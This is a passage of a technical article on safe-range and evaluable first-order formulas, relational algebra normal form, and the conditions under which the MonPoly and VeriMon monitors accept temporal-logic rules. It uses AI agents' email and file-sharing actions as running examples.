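This formula is never true, but NOT mentioned(a) is true of nearly every string. The construction preserves a formula's meaning if and only if the formula is domain independent, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is domain independent.

A cleverer construction would run into the same obstacle. Suppose a program took any formula and either returned a safe-range equivalent or reported that none exists. Only domain-independent formulas have safe-range equivalents, so the program would decide domain independence.

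Every definite formula is equivalent to a safe-range formula, and a program can list all the safe-range formulas. This is consistent with DiPaola's theorem that no procedure can list all the definite formulas with free variables, because listing them this way would also require finding every formula equivalent to one on the safe-range list, and no procedure can do that.

Even for a formula proved domain independent, the construction is a last resort because it needs the same enormous tables as evaluation over the active domain. Someone repairing the formula by hand can usually choose a smaller guard, such as send(a).

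### Allowed and evaluable formulas

Allen Van Gelder and Rodney Topor studied two classes related to safe-range formulas in *Safety and Translation of Relational Calculus Queries* (1991). In one class, the allowed formulas, all free variables are range-restricted, and each quantified variable is range-restricted in the part its quantifier governs. This is nearly the definition of safe-range, but their rules do not let an equality extend a restriction from one variable to another. Raszyk and colleagues point out that the formula B(x) AND x = y is safe-range but not allowed. The event B(x) restricts x, but only the equality can restrict y.

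The literature disagrees about whether every allowed formula is safe-range. *Adding Negation* ranks safe-range as less general than allowed in its historical notes, and includes an exercise to find an allowed formula that is not safe-range. Raszyk and colleagues, however, prove that every allowed formula is safe-range. The only rule that could produce a counterexample lets NOT EXISTS y. P restrict x if NOT P restricts x. In an allowed formula, P must also restrict y, because y is quantified. But P cannot restrict y while NOT P restricts x. If both variables had unrecorded values, P would be false because of y and NOT P would be false because of x, which is impossible. The rule therefore never applies in an allowed formula.

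Allowed formulas are still in use. Laštovička gives a new proof that relational algebra can express all of them. The proof is meant to extend to databases with incomplete or vague information.

Van Gelder and Topor's other class, the evaluable formulas, has a weaker condition on quantified variables. Consider

EXISTS a. (mentioned(a) OR flagged(bob)).

The right side of the OR does not contain a, so the part in parentheses doesn't restrict a, and the formula is neither safe-range nor allowed. It is still domain independent. If Bob is flagged, any value of a works, and there is always one available because every domain that contains the active domain has at least Bob's address. If he is not flagged, a must be a mentioned address. Van Gelder and Topor call a variable like this "constrained", meaning that its value either is recorded or makes no difference.

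The rules for constrained variables resemble those for range restriction. A variable is constrained in every event that contains it and in every part of a formula where it does not occur. To be constrained in P OR Q, it must be constrained in both P and Q. To be constrained in P AND Q, it must be constrained in both or range-restricted in at least one. A formula is evaluable if its free variables are range-restricted and its quantified variables are constrained.

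The query for suspicious brands, those whose products all got the same score from some user, falls into this class. Its normal form is

brand(b) AND EXISTS u, s. NOT EXISTS p. (product(b, p) AND NOT review(p, u, s)).

The variables u and s occur only under a NOT, so the formula fails the safe-range test at their quantifier. The query is still evaluable because both variables are constrained. If the brand has no products, every user and every score satisfies the condition; otherwise, the two values must come from a review. But a program has to rewrite the query before it can use finite tables for every part.

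Van Gelder and Topor proved that a formula with no equalities and no repeated predicates (here, event names) is domain independent exactly if it is evaluable. The theorem has to exclude equalities between variables because B(x) AND x = y is domain independent but not evaluable. A program can check whether a formula is evaluable, so it can decide domain independence for every formula the theorem covers. This is consistent with the undecidability result because a formula can contain a contradiction such as flagged(b) AND NOT flagged(b) only if it repeats a name.

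By the theorem, a rejection can show that a query is domain dependent. Suppose the query for suspicious brands also returned the users, which leaves u free. Nothing restricts u, so the query is no longer evaluable. It still contains no equalities and uses each of its three event names once, so it must be domain dependent. A developer then knows that no rewriting with the same meaning will help. When a formula repeats a name or contains an equality, it may be rejected even though it is domain independent. *Adding Negation* notes that domain independence is also decidable for formulas that use only AND, OR and EXISTS, even with repeated names.

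The examples show how the classes overlap:

| Formula | Safe-range | Allowed | Evaluable | Domain independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send(a) AND NOT mentioned(a) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B(x) AND x = y | yes | no | no | yes |
| EXISTS a. (mentioned(a) OR flagged(bob)) | no | no | yes | yes |
| NOT mentioned(a) AND (EXISTS b. flagged(b) AND NOT flagged(b)) | no | no | no | yes |
| mentioned(a) OR approved(b) | no | no | no | no |

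Evaluable formulas are more convenient to write than allowed ones but not more expressive, because Van Gelder and Topor also showed how to translate each evaluable formula into an equivalent allowed one. For the formula in the third row, moving the quantifier is enough, since (EXISTS a. mentioned(a)) OR flagged(bob) is allowed and therefore safe-range.

### Relational algebra normal form

The answer to a safe-range formula is finite, but a monitor that evaluates a formula part by part also needs a finite table for each part. Relational algebra normal form guarantees this. Raszyk and colleagues define it by rules that correspond to table operations. In each row, P and Q must themselves be in the normal form:

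| Form | Condition | Table operation |
|---|---|---|
| An event, or x = ann | none | read the recorded rows, or make a table with one row |
| P AND Q | none | join: combine the rows that agree on shared variables |
| P AND NOT Q | all free variables of Q are free in P | antijoin |
| P AND x = y | x or y is free in P | keep the rows with equal values, or copy a column |
| P AND NOT x = y | x and y are free in P | keep the rows with different values |
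| P OR Q | P and Q have the same free variables | union |
| EXISTS x. P | x is free in P | remove the column for x |
| NOT P | P has no free variables | exchange true and false |

The formula send(a) AND NOT mentioned(a) meets the condition for P AND NOT Q, so a monitor can compute it with one antijoin, without a table for NOT mentioned(a). Kuhns had the same idea of treating "but not" as a single operator. He required each part to be definite, which depends on what the part means. The conditions here concern only the variables that occur in each part, so a program can check them.

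A safe-range formula need not be in this form. In Tirore's formula R(x, y) AND (NOT P(x) OR Q(y)), NOT P(x) stands alone on one side of an OR, and the two sides have different free variables. Suppose Ann is a colleague who received the files "plan" and "key", Bob is an outsider who received "plan", and only "key" is secret. The whole formula has a finite answer, the pairs (ann, key) and (bob, plan). But the part in parentheses is true of any address other than Ann's paired with any file name, and of any address paired with "key". A monitor can't store all these pairs in a finite table.

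Tirore repairs the formula by distributing R(x, y) over the OR:

(R(x, y) AND NOT P(x)) OR (R(x, y) AND Q(y))

Now the left side gives (bob, plan), the right side gives (ann, key), and their union is the answer. All parts have finite tables.

A guard can also stand too far away from the negation that needs it. The search for people who already have every file,

send(a) AND NOT EXISTS f. (file(f) AND NOT shared(a, f)),

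is safe-range because send(a) restricts a. But inside the quantifier, shared(a, f) contains the variable a and file(f) does not, which violates the condition for P AND NOT Q. The part in parentheses is true of every file together with any address that lacks it, including addresses that nobody has registered. A copy of send(a) inside the parentheses would supply the missing guard. *Adding Negation* proves that rewriting steps of this kind can bring every safe-range formula into relational algebra normal form.

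Finite tables can still be large. Suppose that a rule concerns forwarded messages in which the sender x and the recipient y are not both colleagues:

forwarded(x, y) AND NOT (colleague(x) AND colleague(y))

This formula is in relational algebra normal form. With 1,000 colleagues, however, the table for colleague(x) AND colleague(y) has a million rows, even if the agent has forwarded only one message. An equivalent formula avoids this table:

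(forwarded(x, y) AND NOT colleague(x)) OR (forwarded(x, y) AND NOT colleague(y))

It has more parts, but no table has more rows than there are forwarded messages or colleagues, except the final union, which can have up to twice as many before duplicates are removed. Raszyk and colleagues use a formula of this shape to show that choosing between two equivalent normal forms can change the amount of computation needed for evaluation by an arbitrarily large factor.

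## The formulas that MonPoly and VeriMon accept

MonPoly and VeriMon both compute a finite table for every part of a formula, so they need conditions much like those of relational algebra normal form. Temporal operators add further conditions, because a monitor has to carry some tables from one time point to the next and, for rules about the future, wait for events that have not happened yet.

### Evaluating the running rule table by table

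Before it reads any events, a monitor turns the formula into a tree. For send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a), the top of the tree is AND NOT. One branch holds send(a), and the other holds ONCE with mentioned(a) below it. At each time point, the monitor works upwards from the leaves:

1. It collects the addresses in the new send events and in the new mentioned events.
2. It adds the newly mentioned addresses to a table that it keeps for ONCE.
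3. It antijoins the table for send(a) with the table for ONCE, and outputs the rows that remain.

On the three-event trace this gives:

| Time point | send(a) | mentioned(a) | Stored table for ONCE | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ann | ann | none |
| 1 | ann | none | ann | none |
| 2 | bob | none | ann | bob |

The monitor has to keep only the table for ONCE until the next time point. It can discard the events themselves, and if the user types Ann's address a thousand times, the table still has one row.

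A rule with a time limit needs more bookkeeping. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, give each stored row an age, which is the time since the row entered the table. Suppose that the user can take an address back, and that a mention expires after an hour. The violation form is then

send(a) AND NOT (NOT revoked(a) SINCE[0,3600] mentioned(a)).

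The part in parentheses means that the user mentioned a within the last hour and has not revoked it since. At each time point, the monitor updates the table for SINCE as follows:

1. It adds the time since the previous time point to every age and deletes the rows that are now too old.
2. It deletes the rows that fail the left side of SINCE, which here means the addresses that the user has just revoked.
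3. It adds the rows that satisfy the right side, with age 0.

The answer consists of the rows whose age has reached the interval's lower limit, which is 0 here. If we extend the trace by two events, the table develops like this:

| Time-stamp | Event | Stored rows (address, age) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mentioned(ann) | (ann, 0) | none |
| 20 | send(ann) | (ann, 20) | none |
| 50 | send(bob) | (ann, 50) | bob |
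| 60 | revoked(ann) | none | none |
| 70 | send(ann) | none | ann |

The order of the steps matters when a single time point contains both revoked(ann) and mentioned(ann). The monitor deletes the old row and then adds a new one, so Ann's address remains permitted. This agrees with the definition of SINCE, which checks the left side only at time points after the one where the right side held.

If the interval has no upper limit, the ages would grow forever, so the 2008 algorithm stops counting at the lower limit. A row that has reached that age stays old enough. For ONCE without an interval, the lower limit is 0, so the first table above needs no ages. VeriMon differs slightly in that it keeps one table for each time-stamp in the interval and takes the union of these tables. MonPoly also reuses parts of earlier unions, because the intervals of neighboring time points overlap.

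Basin and colleagues prove in the 2008 paper that the total number of rows in the stored tables is at most polynomial in the number of different values seen so far, however long the monitor has been running. The theorem assumes that all temporal parts of the formula and their direct parts have finite answers. It also assumes a fixed maximum number of time points per time-stamp. Without this maximum, a formula about the future can require the monitor to keep a separate table for each of arbitrarily many time points, even if all of them contain the same single value. A recorder with a coarse clock could produce such a trace.

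### Conditions on the variables

VeriMon's source code defines its exact conditions as a function that goes through the formula and returns true or false (Schneider and Traytel, 2019, *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*). Every event passes. An equality on its own passes only if at least one side is a constant. The conditions for the other operators follow from the table operations.

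Both sides of an **OR** must have the same free variables, because the monitor computes OR as a union of two tables, which must have the same columns. The formula mentioned(a) OR approved(b) breaks this rule because the row for Ann in the "mentioned" table has no entry for b.

**AND.** The monitor joins the two tables, and a join works for any combination of columns. A comparison such as s <= 10000 has infinitely many solutions, but when it comes after AND, the monitor can use it to filter the rows of the other side, provided that the other side contains all the variables in the comparison.

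MonPoly allows NOT before a part with free variables in only three forms: P AND NOT Q, (NOT P) SINCE Q, and (NOT P) UNTIL Q. (P UNTIL[x,y] Q holds if Q holds at some time point between x and y units ahead and P holds at every time point from the present one until just before that one.) In each form, the part without NOT provides a finite table, from which the monitor deletes rows. The negated part must not have variables that this table lacks, as in relational algebra normal form.

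If a part of a formula has no free variables, its table can only mean true or false, and NOT swaps the two. MonPoly therefore accepts NOT EXISTS a. send(a), "the agent sends nothing at this time point". The original VeriMon rejects this formula because its list of cases does not include it, although its algorithm could handle it. VeriMon does accept the equivalent formula 0 = 0 AND NOT EXISTS a. send(a). The conditions that Huerta y Munive compiles from later versions include the missing case.

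The order of the conjuncts also matters in VeriMon. It accepts `send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)` but rejects `NOT ONCE mentioned(a) AND send(a)`, because it looks for the guard, `send(a)`, on the left. Huerta y Munive keeps this restriction in the 2022 extension because handling the reverse order would lengthen the correctness proof, and a separate program can swap the two sides.

**EXISTS, PREV and NEXT** add no condition on variables. PREV and NEXT each take the table from a neighboring time point if the time between the two points lies in the operator's interval.

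**SINCE and UNTIL.** Every free variable on the left must also be free on the right. To see why, consider

open(s) SINCE mentioned(a),

When the user mentions Ann, the formula "session s has been open ever since the user mentioned a" is true of Ann's address together with any value of s, including values that name no session. This is because no later time point exists yet at which the session would have to be open. UNTIL has the same problem, because its left side does not have to hold at any time point if its right side is true now.

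The condition is stricter than necessary for some intervals. With SINCE[1,60], the mention must have occurred at least one second earlier, so the session must be open at the present time point. The recorded open events therefore limit s to finitely many values. VeriMon still rejects the formula, because its condition on variables does not depend on the interval.

ONCE P and EVENTUALLY P are abbreviations for TRUE SINCE P and TRUE UNTIL P. They always meet the condition on variables because TRUE has no variables. VeriMon represents TRUE as a table with one row and no columns. Joining another table with this one leaves the other table unchanged, because the single row matches every row and adds no values.

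### Why future operators need a time limit

The 2008 paper illustrates future operators with a program that must copy each input to its output within five time units. The violation form is in(x) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,5] out(x), and the trace is this:

| Time point | Time-stamp | in | out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 3 | none | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | none | none |
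| 5 | 9 | 4 | none |
| 6 | 13 | none | 4 |

The only breach is x = 3 at time point 3. Its deadline is time 11, so the monitor cannot report it at time point 5, when the clock shows 9. The monitor can report the breach at time point 6, when the clock shows 13 and any further output of 3 would be too late.

In the meantime, the monitor keeps the table for in(x) in a buffer. VeriMon gives every binary operator such a buffer because one side may have tables for time points that the other side can't evaluate yet. For each time point waiting on an UNTIL, it also stores the time-stamp, the relevant rows of the left side and the answers found so far. It releases the answers only after the interval has passed, even if they can no longer change. At time point 6, the output 4 has arrived in time, but VeriMon still doesn't complete time point 5 because its interval lasts until time 14.

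If EVENTUALLY had no upper limit, its interval would never end, so the monitor could never report a missing output and its buffer would grow with each new input. MonPoly and VeriMon therefore reject UNTIL and EVENTUALLY without an upper limit. VeriMon also requires one for NEXT, although NEXT only looks one time point ahead, because its test measures how far a formula looks ahead in units of time, and the next event may be arbitrarily late.

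A finished log may end before a deadline. By default, MonPoly adds a final time point with the largest time-stamp it can represent, which closes every interval. In effect, this assumes that nothing happened after the log ended. If an agent must confirm each order within ten minutes, a run that the recorder cut off after two minutes, with an order still unconfirmed, would count as a breach. The option -nonewlastts turns this behavior off.

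For a finished log, a user can also replace a missing upper limit with a number larger than the last time-stamp. Basin and colleagues advise some care with this in their 2017 tool description. The new formula is not, in general, equivalent to the original, and MonPoly may print nothing until it has read the last entry.

### Testing a formula with -check and -negate

MonPoly's -check option tests a formula without monitoring anything. The user supplies the formula and a signature file, which lists the events and the types of their arguments, such as send(string). MonPoly applies some automatic rewriting and then reports whether it can monitor the result, which it calls the analyzed formula.

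The 2017 description shows the report for the rule that nobody may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. In MonPoly's language, the operator SUM adds up the withdrawals of each user. If we abbreviate "user u has withdrawn a total of s in the last 30 days" as total(s, u), the report reads in outline:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Input formula | total(s, u) IMPLIES s <= 10000 |
| Analyzed formula | (NOT total(s, u)) OR s <= 10000 |
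| Free variables | s, u |
| Result | not monitorable, because of NOT total(s, u) |
| Reason | a part under NOT should have no free variables, except in the three permitted forms |

MonPoly reports one faulty part, but the formula has another fault. The right side of the OR does not contain u, so the two sides have different free variables. A developer who fixes only the reported part may therefore have to run the check again.

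In this case one option repairs both. With -negate, MonPoly puts a NOT before the formula and pushes it inwards, which gives

total(s, u) AND NOT s <= 10000.

The sums now supply the rows, and the comparison filters them. For the running rule, a developer can enter send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a) and use -negate to produce the violation form. The developer still has to leave out the outer ALWAYS and FORALL. MonPoly does not accept ALWAYS without an interval because it refers to the unlimited future.

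The option -no_rw turns off the rewriting. With both -no_rw and -negate set, MonPoly rejects every formula with free variables, because the analyzed formula then begins with a NOT that the rewriting would otherwise push inwards.

The list of free variables in the report is useful for finding mistakes in a rule. Suppose that a manager must approve each published report within six days, and that a developer enters

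publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m, r)

with -negate. The list contains r, as it should, but also m. If nobody approves a report, no particular manager is to blame, and every value of m satisfies the negated formula. The tool description gives the correct violation form:

publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m, r)

The description also includes a version with FORALL m in front and notes that MonPoly cannot rewrite its negation into a monitorable formula. But that version is a different rule, because it requires an approval from every possible m. No finite log can satisfy this over an infinite domain, so the negation is true of every published report, approved or not. The phrase "a manager" should be expressed with EXISTS inside EVENTUALLY.

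Basin and colleagues recommend looking at the analyzed formula even when MonPoly accepts it, because a simpler one may run faster. For example, if Ann has received 100 files and 50 addresses are flagged, the join in EXISTS f. (shared(a, f) AND flagged(b)) has 5,000 rows before EXISTS removes the column for f. In the equivalent formula (EXISTS f. shared(a, f)) AND flagged(b), EXISTS reduces Ann's 100 rows to one before the join, which then has 50 rows.

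### From temporal databases to a verified monitor

The idea of keeping small tables instead of the whole history comes from databases. A database may have to satisfy constraints on its past states, for example that a salary never falls. In 1995, Jan Chomicki published a method that checks such constraints at each update. It stores extra tables whose size depends on the values that have occurred, not on the number of past states. According to the 2008 paper by Basin and colleagues, Chomicki's method restricted negation and could not handle past and future operators together.

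The 2008 algorithm allows both, as long as the future operators have upper limits. For each temporal part of the formula, it introduces a new event name and computes the table for that name from the previous time points or, if necessary, the following ones. In the running violation form, for instance, a new event p(a) replaces ONCE mentioned(a), and the formula becomes an ordinary database query. Conditions from database theory therefore carry over easily to monitors.

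The paper presents two versions of the algorithm. One represents tables by automata, which can describe certain infinite sets, so it needs no restrictions on NOT or on quantifiers. The other uses finite tables and needs these restrictions. The group first implemented the finite version in Java and tried it on security policies. It then reimplemented this version in OCaml as MonPoly, which it presented in 2012. It published the full theory and the operators for sums and averages in journal articles in 2015.

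These improvements made MonPoly faster and its language richer, but also gave it more places for errors. VeriMon takes the opposite course. Schneider and Traytel simplified MonPoly's algorithm and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The proof establishes two properties:

- Whenever the monitor reports a valuation at a time point, the valuation satisfies the formula there, however the trace continues.
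- If a valuation satisfies the formula at a time point in every possible continuation of the trace, the monitor reports it sooner or later.

The monitor takes the violation form of a rule and reports breaches, so these properties exclude both false alarms and missed breaches for every formula that passes the test. They don't cover a recorder that loses events or a formula that misstates the rule. The proof was useful right away, because when the researchers compared VeriMon with other monitors on random formulas and traces, they found several errors in the faster, unverified tools.

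VeriMon has grown as well. A later version, VeriMon+, adds sums and averages, regular expressions over time, and rules that refer to themselves.

### Why "historically" is rejected

Suppose that an agent may send only to addresses that have been on an allowlist for the whole past hour, and that the recorder writes the current allowlist into every time point as events listed(a). The natural violation form is

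send(a) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[0,3600] listed(a).

MonPoly and the original VeriMon have no table operation for PAST ALWAYS and treat it as NOT ONCE NOT. The two outer negations cancel, which leaves

send(a) AND ONCE[0,3600] NOT listed(a).

The 2008 paper discusses a formula of this shape. Its answer is finite, but the guard send(a) is outside ONCE while the negation is inside it. At each time point, the monitor would have to store all addresses that are not on the list, because the agent might write to any of them within the next hour. Basin and colleagues fix this by rewriting the formula so that there is also a guard inside ONCE.

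A monitor could instead have a separate table operation for PAST ALWAYS. For example, it could compute PAST ALWAYS mentioned(a) without any NOT, by intersecting all the tables for mentioned(a) so far. This works whenever the interval includes the present time point, because the result is then a subset of the present table, which is finite.

If the interval excludes the present, there may be nothing to intersect. The following table shows PAST ALWAYS[10,20] mentioned(a) on the three-event trace:

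| Time point | Time-stamp | Time points 10 to 20 seconds back | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | every string |
| 1 | 20 | time point 0 | ann |
| 2 | 50 | none | every string |

At time point 2 the previous event is 30 seconds old, so the interval is empty and the condition holds vacuously. This can happen after any pause in a trace, not only at its beginning, and agent runs pause often, for instance while the agent waits for the user. If P has no free variables, an empty interval is no problem because the answer is "true". If P has free variables, the answer alternates between finite and infinite, and an ordinary table with a column for the variable a can represent only the finite case.

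Users of VeriMon+ had a way around this, which Huerta y Munive quotes from earlier work by N. Hauser. For the interval [10,20], it replaces PAST ALWAYS[10,20] P by

ONCE[10,20] P AND NOT ONCE[10,20] ((ONCE[0,20] P OR EVENTUALLY[0,20] P) AND NOT P).

The first part collects the values for which P held at least once in the interval. The rest removes those for which P also failed at least once in the interval, and the part with OR supplies the guard for the inner NOT. Huerta y Munive presents the two formulas as equivalent, but they differ if the interval is empty. In that case PAST ALWAYS is true of every value, while the replacement is true of no value because its first part fails. The replacement also contains EVENTUALLY, so a monitor may have to wait up to ten seconds to evaluate a formula about the past.

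### The larger fragment of 2022

Huerta y Munive's own solution lets a table change its columns from one time point to the next. When PAST ALWAYS[10,20] mentioned(a) holds vacuously, the value of a makes no difference, so the monitor can use the table it already uses for TRUE, which has one row and no columns. On the trace, the formula has a finite table at all three time points, with this table at time points 0 and 2 and an ordinary table with the row "ann" at time point 1.

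Two definitions make this precise. The dynamic free variables of a formula at a time point are, roughly, the free variables whose values affect whether the formula is true there. In the example, they are {a} at time point 1 and the empty set at the other time points. They depend on the trace, so a monitor cannot compute them in advance, and Huerta y Munive uses them only in the correctness proof.

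The test that runs before monitoring uses the safe sets of free variables instead. For each part of the formula, it computes a collection of all the sets of columns that the part's table might have at some time point. For PAST ALWAYS[10,20] mentioned(a), the collection contains the empty set and {a}. If the test finds no permissible set of columns for a formula, the collection is empty and the monitor rejects the formula. The main rules are these:

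- An event has one safe set, which contains all its variables.
- For P AND Q, the test combines each safe set of P with each safe set of Q, because a join keeps the columns of both.
- P AND NOT Q is acceptable if every safe set of Q lies within every safe set of P. The result has the safe sets of P.
- For P OR Q, both sides must have the same free variables, and each table must contain either all of them or none. Alternatively, one side may have no free variables at all.
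- For P SINCE Q and P UNTIL Q, the table for Q must always have all its columns, and the free variables of P must occur in Q.

The rule for OR needs a new way to compute unions. If either table is the one for TRUE, so is the result; otherwise the monitor forms the usual union. The new test therefore accepts outage() OR mentioned(a), where outage() is an event without arguments. During an outage every address satisfies this formula, and at other times only the mentioned ones do. The older test rejects it because the two sides have different free variables.

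Huerta y Munive also adds two temporal operators, TRIGGER and RELEASE. P TRIGGER Q means NOT (NOT P SINCE NOT Q). It is true when, at every time point in the interval, Q held or P has held at some later time point up to now. For example, reviewed(a) TRIGGER listed(a) means that a has been on the allowlist without a break since its latest review, or since the start of the trace if there was no review. Because FALSE never holds, FALSE TRIGGER Q requires Q to have held at every time point in the interval, so it is equivalent to PAST ALWAYS Q. RELEASE is the same operator for the future.

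When the interval excludes the present, the test requires the same free variables on both sides of TRIGGER. FALSE has no free variables, so a user has to write it as NOT a = a, which is never true but contains the variable a. Huerta y Munive would like to remove this inconvenience in later work.

The paper's example of a newly accepted formula is PAST ALWAYS[1,2] p(x), written with TRIGGER in this way. Huerta y Munive proves that the new test accepts everything that the combined older test accepts, so this example shows that the fragment has become strictly larger. Negated forms can also pass. One case in the paper concerns vaccines in containers that stop cooling after a certain time:

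arrived(x) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[n,m] travelling(x).

This finds packages that have arrived and were not travelling throughout the critical period. The older test rejects the formula if n is greater than 0.

For agent rules, the new fragment makes it easier to accidentally write a rule that holds vacuously. An example is send(a) AND NOT PAST ALWAYS[10,20] mentioned(a) on the three-event trace. At time point 2, the table for send(a) contains Bob's address, and the table for PAST ALWAYS[10,20] mentioned(a) is the table for TRUE, a single row without columns. That row matches every row, so the antijoin removes Bob's address. The monitor reports nothing, which is correct by the definition of PAST ALWAYS but probably not what the rule's author wanted. To catch the email to Bob, the author can add OR (send(a) AND NOT ONCE[10,20] mentioned(a)), which reports every send without a mention in the interval.

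The test still rejects some combinations of operators, such as ONCE PAST ALWAYS[1,2] p(x), because the table under ONCE may lose its column and the monitor still computes ONCE with ordinary unions. Huerta y Munive suggests using the new kind of union there too. Even without this step, the extension increased the correctness proof from about 1,000 lines to more than 3,000.

The enlargement is in a separate branch of the original VeriMon. As of 2022, Huerta y Munive had begun to transfer it to VeriMon+ but had not finished. The February 2026 edition of Schneider and Traytel's formalization still has the original conditions and has neither TRIGGER nor RELEASE. The MonPoly conditions described here are those of version 1.1.7, from 2017. The project's SourceForge page, ETH Zurich's *MonPoly*, now refers developers to a Bitbucket repository. Users of newer builds can run -check to see whether their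 build accepts a particular formula.

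## Rewriting a formula into monitorable form

A safe-range formula has a finite answer, but MonPoly and VeriMon still reject it if one of its parts has an infinite answer. Often the formula already contains a suitable guard, but in the wrong place. A rewriter is a program that copies the guard to where the monitor needs it without changing the formula's answer.

MonPoly's built-in rewriter works in up to two rounds. The first mainly removes abbreviations and double negations and pushes negations inwards, according to Basin and colleagues' 2017 tool description. If the result is still not monitorable, the second round tries further rules.

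### From a rule to a formula without abbreviations

The first round replaces five operators:

| Operator | Replacement |
|---|---|
| P IMPLIES Q | NOT P OR Q |
| P EQUIV Q ("P if and only if Q") | (NOT P OR Q) AND (P OR NOT Q) |
| FORALL x. P | NOT EXISTS x. NOT P |
| ALWAYS[x,y] P | NOT EVENTUALLY[x,y] NOT P |
| PAST ALWAYS[x,y] P | NOT ONCE[x,y] NOT P |

Suppose that an agent may send files only to colleagues, and never secret files. With R(x, y) for "address x received file y", P(x) for "x belongs to a colleague" and Q(y) for "y is secret", the rule is R(x, y) IMPLIES (P(x) AND NOT Q(y)). If the developer enters it with the option -negate, the first round goes as follows:

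1. The option puts a NOT in front: NOT (R(x, y) IMPLIES (P(x) AND NOT Q(y))).
2. Removing IMPLIES gives NOT (NOT R(x, y) OR (P(x) AND NOT Q(y))).
3. Pushing the outer NOT through the OR gives R(x, y) AND NOT (P(x) AND NOT Q(y)).
4. Pushing the remaining NOT through the AND gives R(x, y) AND (NOT P(x) OR Q(y)).

The last line is Tirore's example of a safe-range formula that a monitor cannot evaluate directly. The second round repairs it by distributing R(x, y) over the OR:

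(R(x, y) AND NOT P(x)) OR (R(x, y) AND Q(y))

Every part now has a finite table, and the monitor accepts the formula.

### When to copy a guard

Distributing every AND over every OR would also be correct, but it would make many formulas longer for no benefit. MonPoly's rules come from Samuel Müller's 2009 doctoral thesis, which attaches a condition to each rule. The rewriter pushes a guard A into a target B only if some variable is range-restricted in A and is free but not range-restricted in B.

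R(x, y) and NOT P(x) meet the condition because x is free but unrestricted in NOT P(x), and R(x, y) restricts it. In send(a) AND mentioned(a), both parts already restrict a, so the rewriter leaves the formula unchanged.

For an OR, it matters which part counts as the target. Tirore compares three possibilities, which give different results when R(x, y) is the guard:

| Target of R(x, y) | Test the left side only | Test each side | Test the OR as a whole |
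|---|---|---|---|
| NOT P(x) OR Q(y) | push | push | push |
| P(x) OR NOT Q(y) | no push | push | push |
| P(x) OR Q(y) | no push | no push | push |

Müller's condition tests only the left side, so the result depends on the order in which the developer wrote the two sides. It allows R(x, y) to be distributed over NOT P(x) OR Q(y) but not over Q(y) OR NOT P(x). Tirore's own rewriter tests each side but still misses the third row, where P(x) restricts x and Q(y) restricts y, so neither side has an unrestricted variable. The OR as a whole restricts neither variable, though, and a monitor rejects it because the two tables have different columns. Tirore considers the third test the best of the three but did not have time to implement it.

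### Copying a guard under EXISTS

If x is not free in A, then

A AND EXISTS x. B = A AND EXISTS x. (A AND B).

A does not depend on x, so if A is true outside the quantifier, it is also true inside for every value of x. A similar rule copies a guard into a negation. A AND NOT B is equivalent to A AND NOT (A AND B), because removing the rows that satisfy B from A's table leaves the same rows as removing those that satisfy both A and B.

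Together, the two rules repair the search for people who already have every file in a project, send(a) AND NOT EXISTS f. (file(f) AND NOT shared(a, f)). The part in parentheses lacks a guard for a. The first step takes send(a) through the NOT and the second takes it under the quantifier. Without the redundant copy between them, the result is

send(a) AND NOT EXISTS f. (send(a) AND file(f) AND NOT shared(a, f)).

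Now send(a) and file(f) supply a finite table of addresses and files, from which the monitor removes the pairs in shared(a, f).

The requirement that x is not free in A was missing from Müller's version of the rule. Suppose that the agent may send files only to people who have signed every required form, and that the developer uses the letter f first for the file and then again for the form:

send(a, f) AND EXISTS f. (form(f) AND NOT signed(a, f))

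This is legal, because the quantifier gives f a new meaning inside the parentheses. The push condition is met, since a is unrestricted there and send(a, f) restricts it. If a rewriter simply copies the guard, it gets

send(a, f) AND EXISTS f. (send(a, f) AND form(f) AND NOT signed(a, f)).

The quantifier has captured the f in the copied guard. The new formula finds only cases where the agent also sends Ann an unsigned form. If it sends her the file "plan" and she has not signed the confidentiality form, the original formula reports (ann, plan) and the rewritten one reports nothing. Renaming the second f to g before copying avoids the error:

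send(a, f) AND EXISTS g. (send(a, f) AND form(g) AND NOT signed(a, g))

The safe-range normal form begins with such a renaming. According to Tirore, MonPoly's rewriter also captured variables when it put a quantifier in front of a formula that already used the quantifier's variable. VeriMon avoids name clashes by representing each variable as a number, which counts the quantifiers between the variable and the one that binds it. A program that moves a guard under a quantifier must add one to the numbers of the guard's free variables. Tirore proved the corrected rule with this adjustment.

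### Copying a guard into the past

A guard at the present time point does not supply candidate values for earlier ones. In the rule about addresses that have been on an allowlist for the whole past hour, the violation form became

send(a) AND ONCE[0,3600] NOT listed(a).

The missing guard can go inside ONCE as a statement about the future:

send(a) AND ONCE[0,3600] (EVENTUALLY[0,3600] send(a) AND NOT listed(a))

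If a was unlisted 500 seconds before the send, then the send comes 500 seconds after that time point, so the same interval works in both directions. The monitor now needs to store only the unlisted addresses to which the agent sends within an hour.

With the rewritten formula, the monitor reports the breach about an hour after the email, although the log already contained all the relevant events when the agent sent it. This delay occurs because ONCE includes the present time point, where the new part of the formula covers the next hour, and the monitor waits for that whole interval to pass.

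If ONCE has no upper limit, this repair fails altogether, because the added EVENTUALLY has no upper limit either and the monitor rejects it. Suppose that the rule requires an address to have been on the allowlist since the start of the trace. A developer can write the violation form by hand with past operators only:

send(a) AND NOT (listed(a) SINCE (listed(a) AND NOT PREV TRUE))

The first time point is the only one without a predecessor, so NOT PREV TRUE holds only there. The part in parentheses therefore requires that a was listed at the first time point and at every one since. All its tables are finite, and the monitor can report a breach immediately.

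A guard can also come from the other side of the same SINCE. VeriMon rejects the earlier example open(s) SINCE[1,60] mentioned(a) because s does not occur on the right. Copying the left side to the right gives a formula that meets its condition:

open(s) SINCE[1,60] (EVENTUALLY[1,60] open(s) AND mentioned(a))

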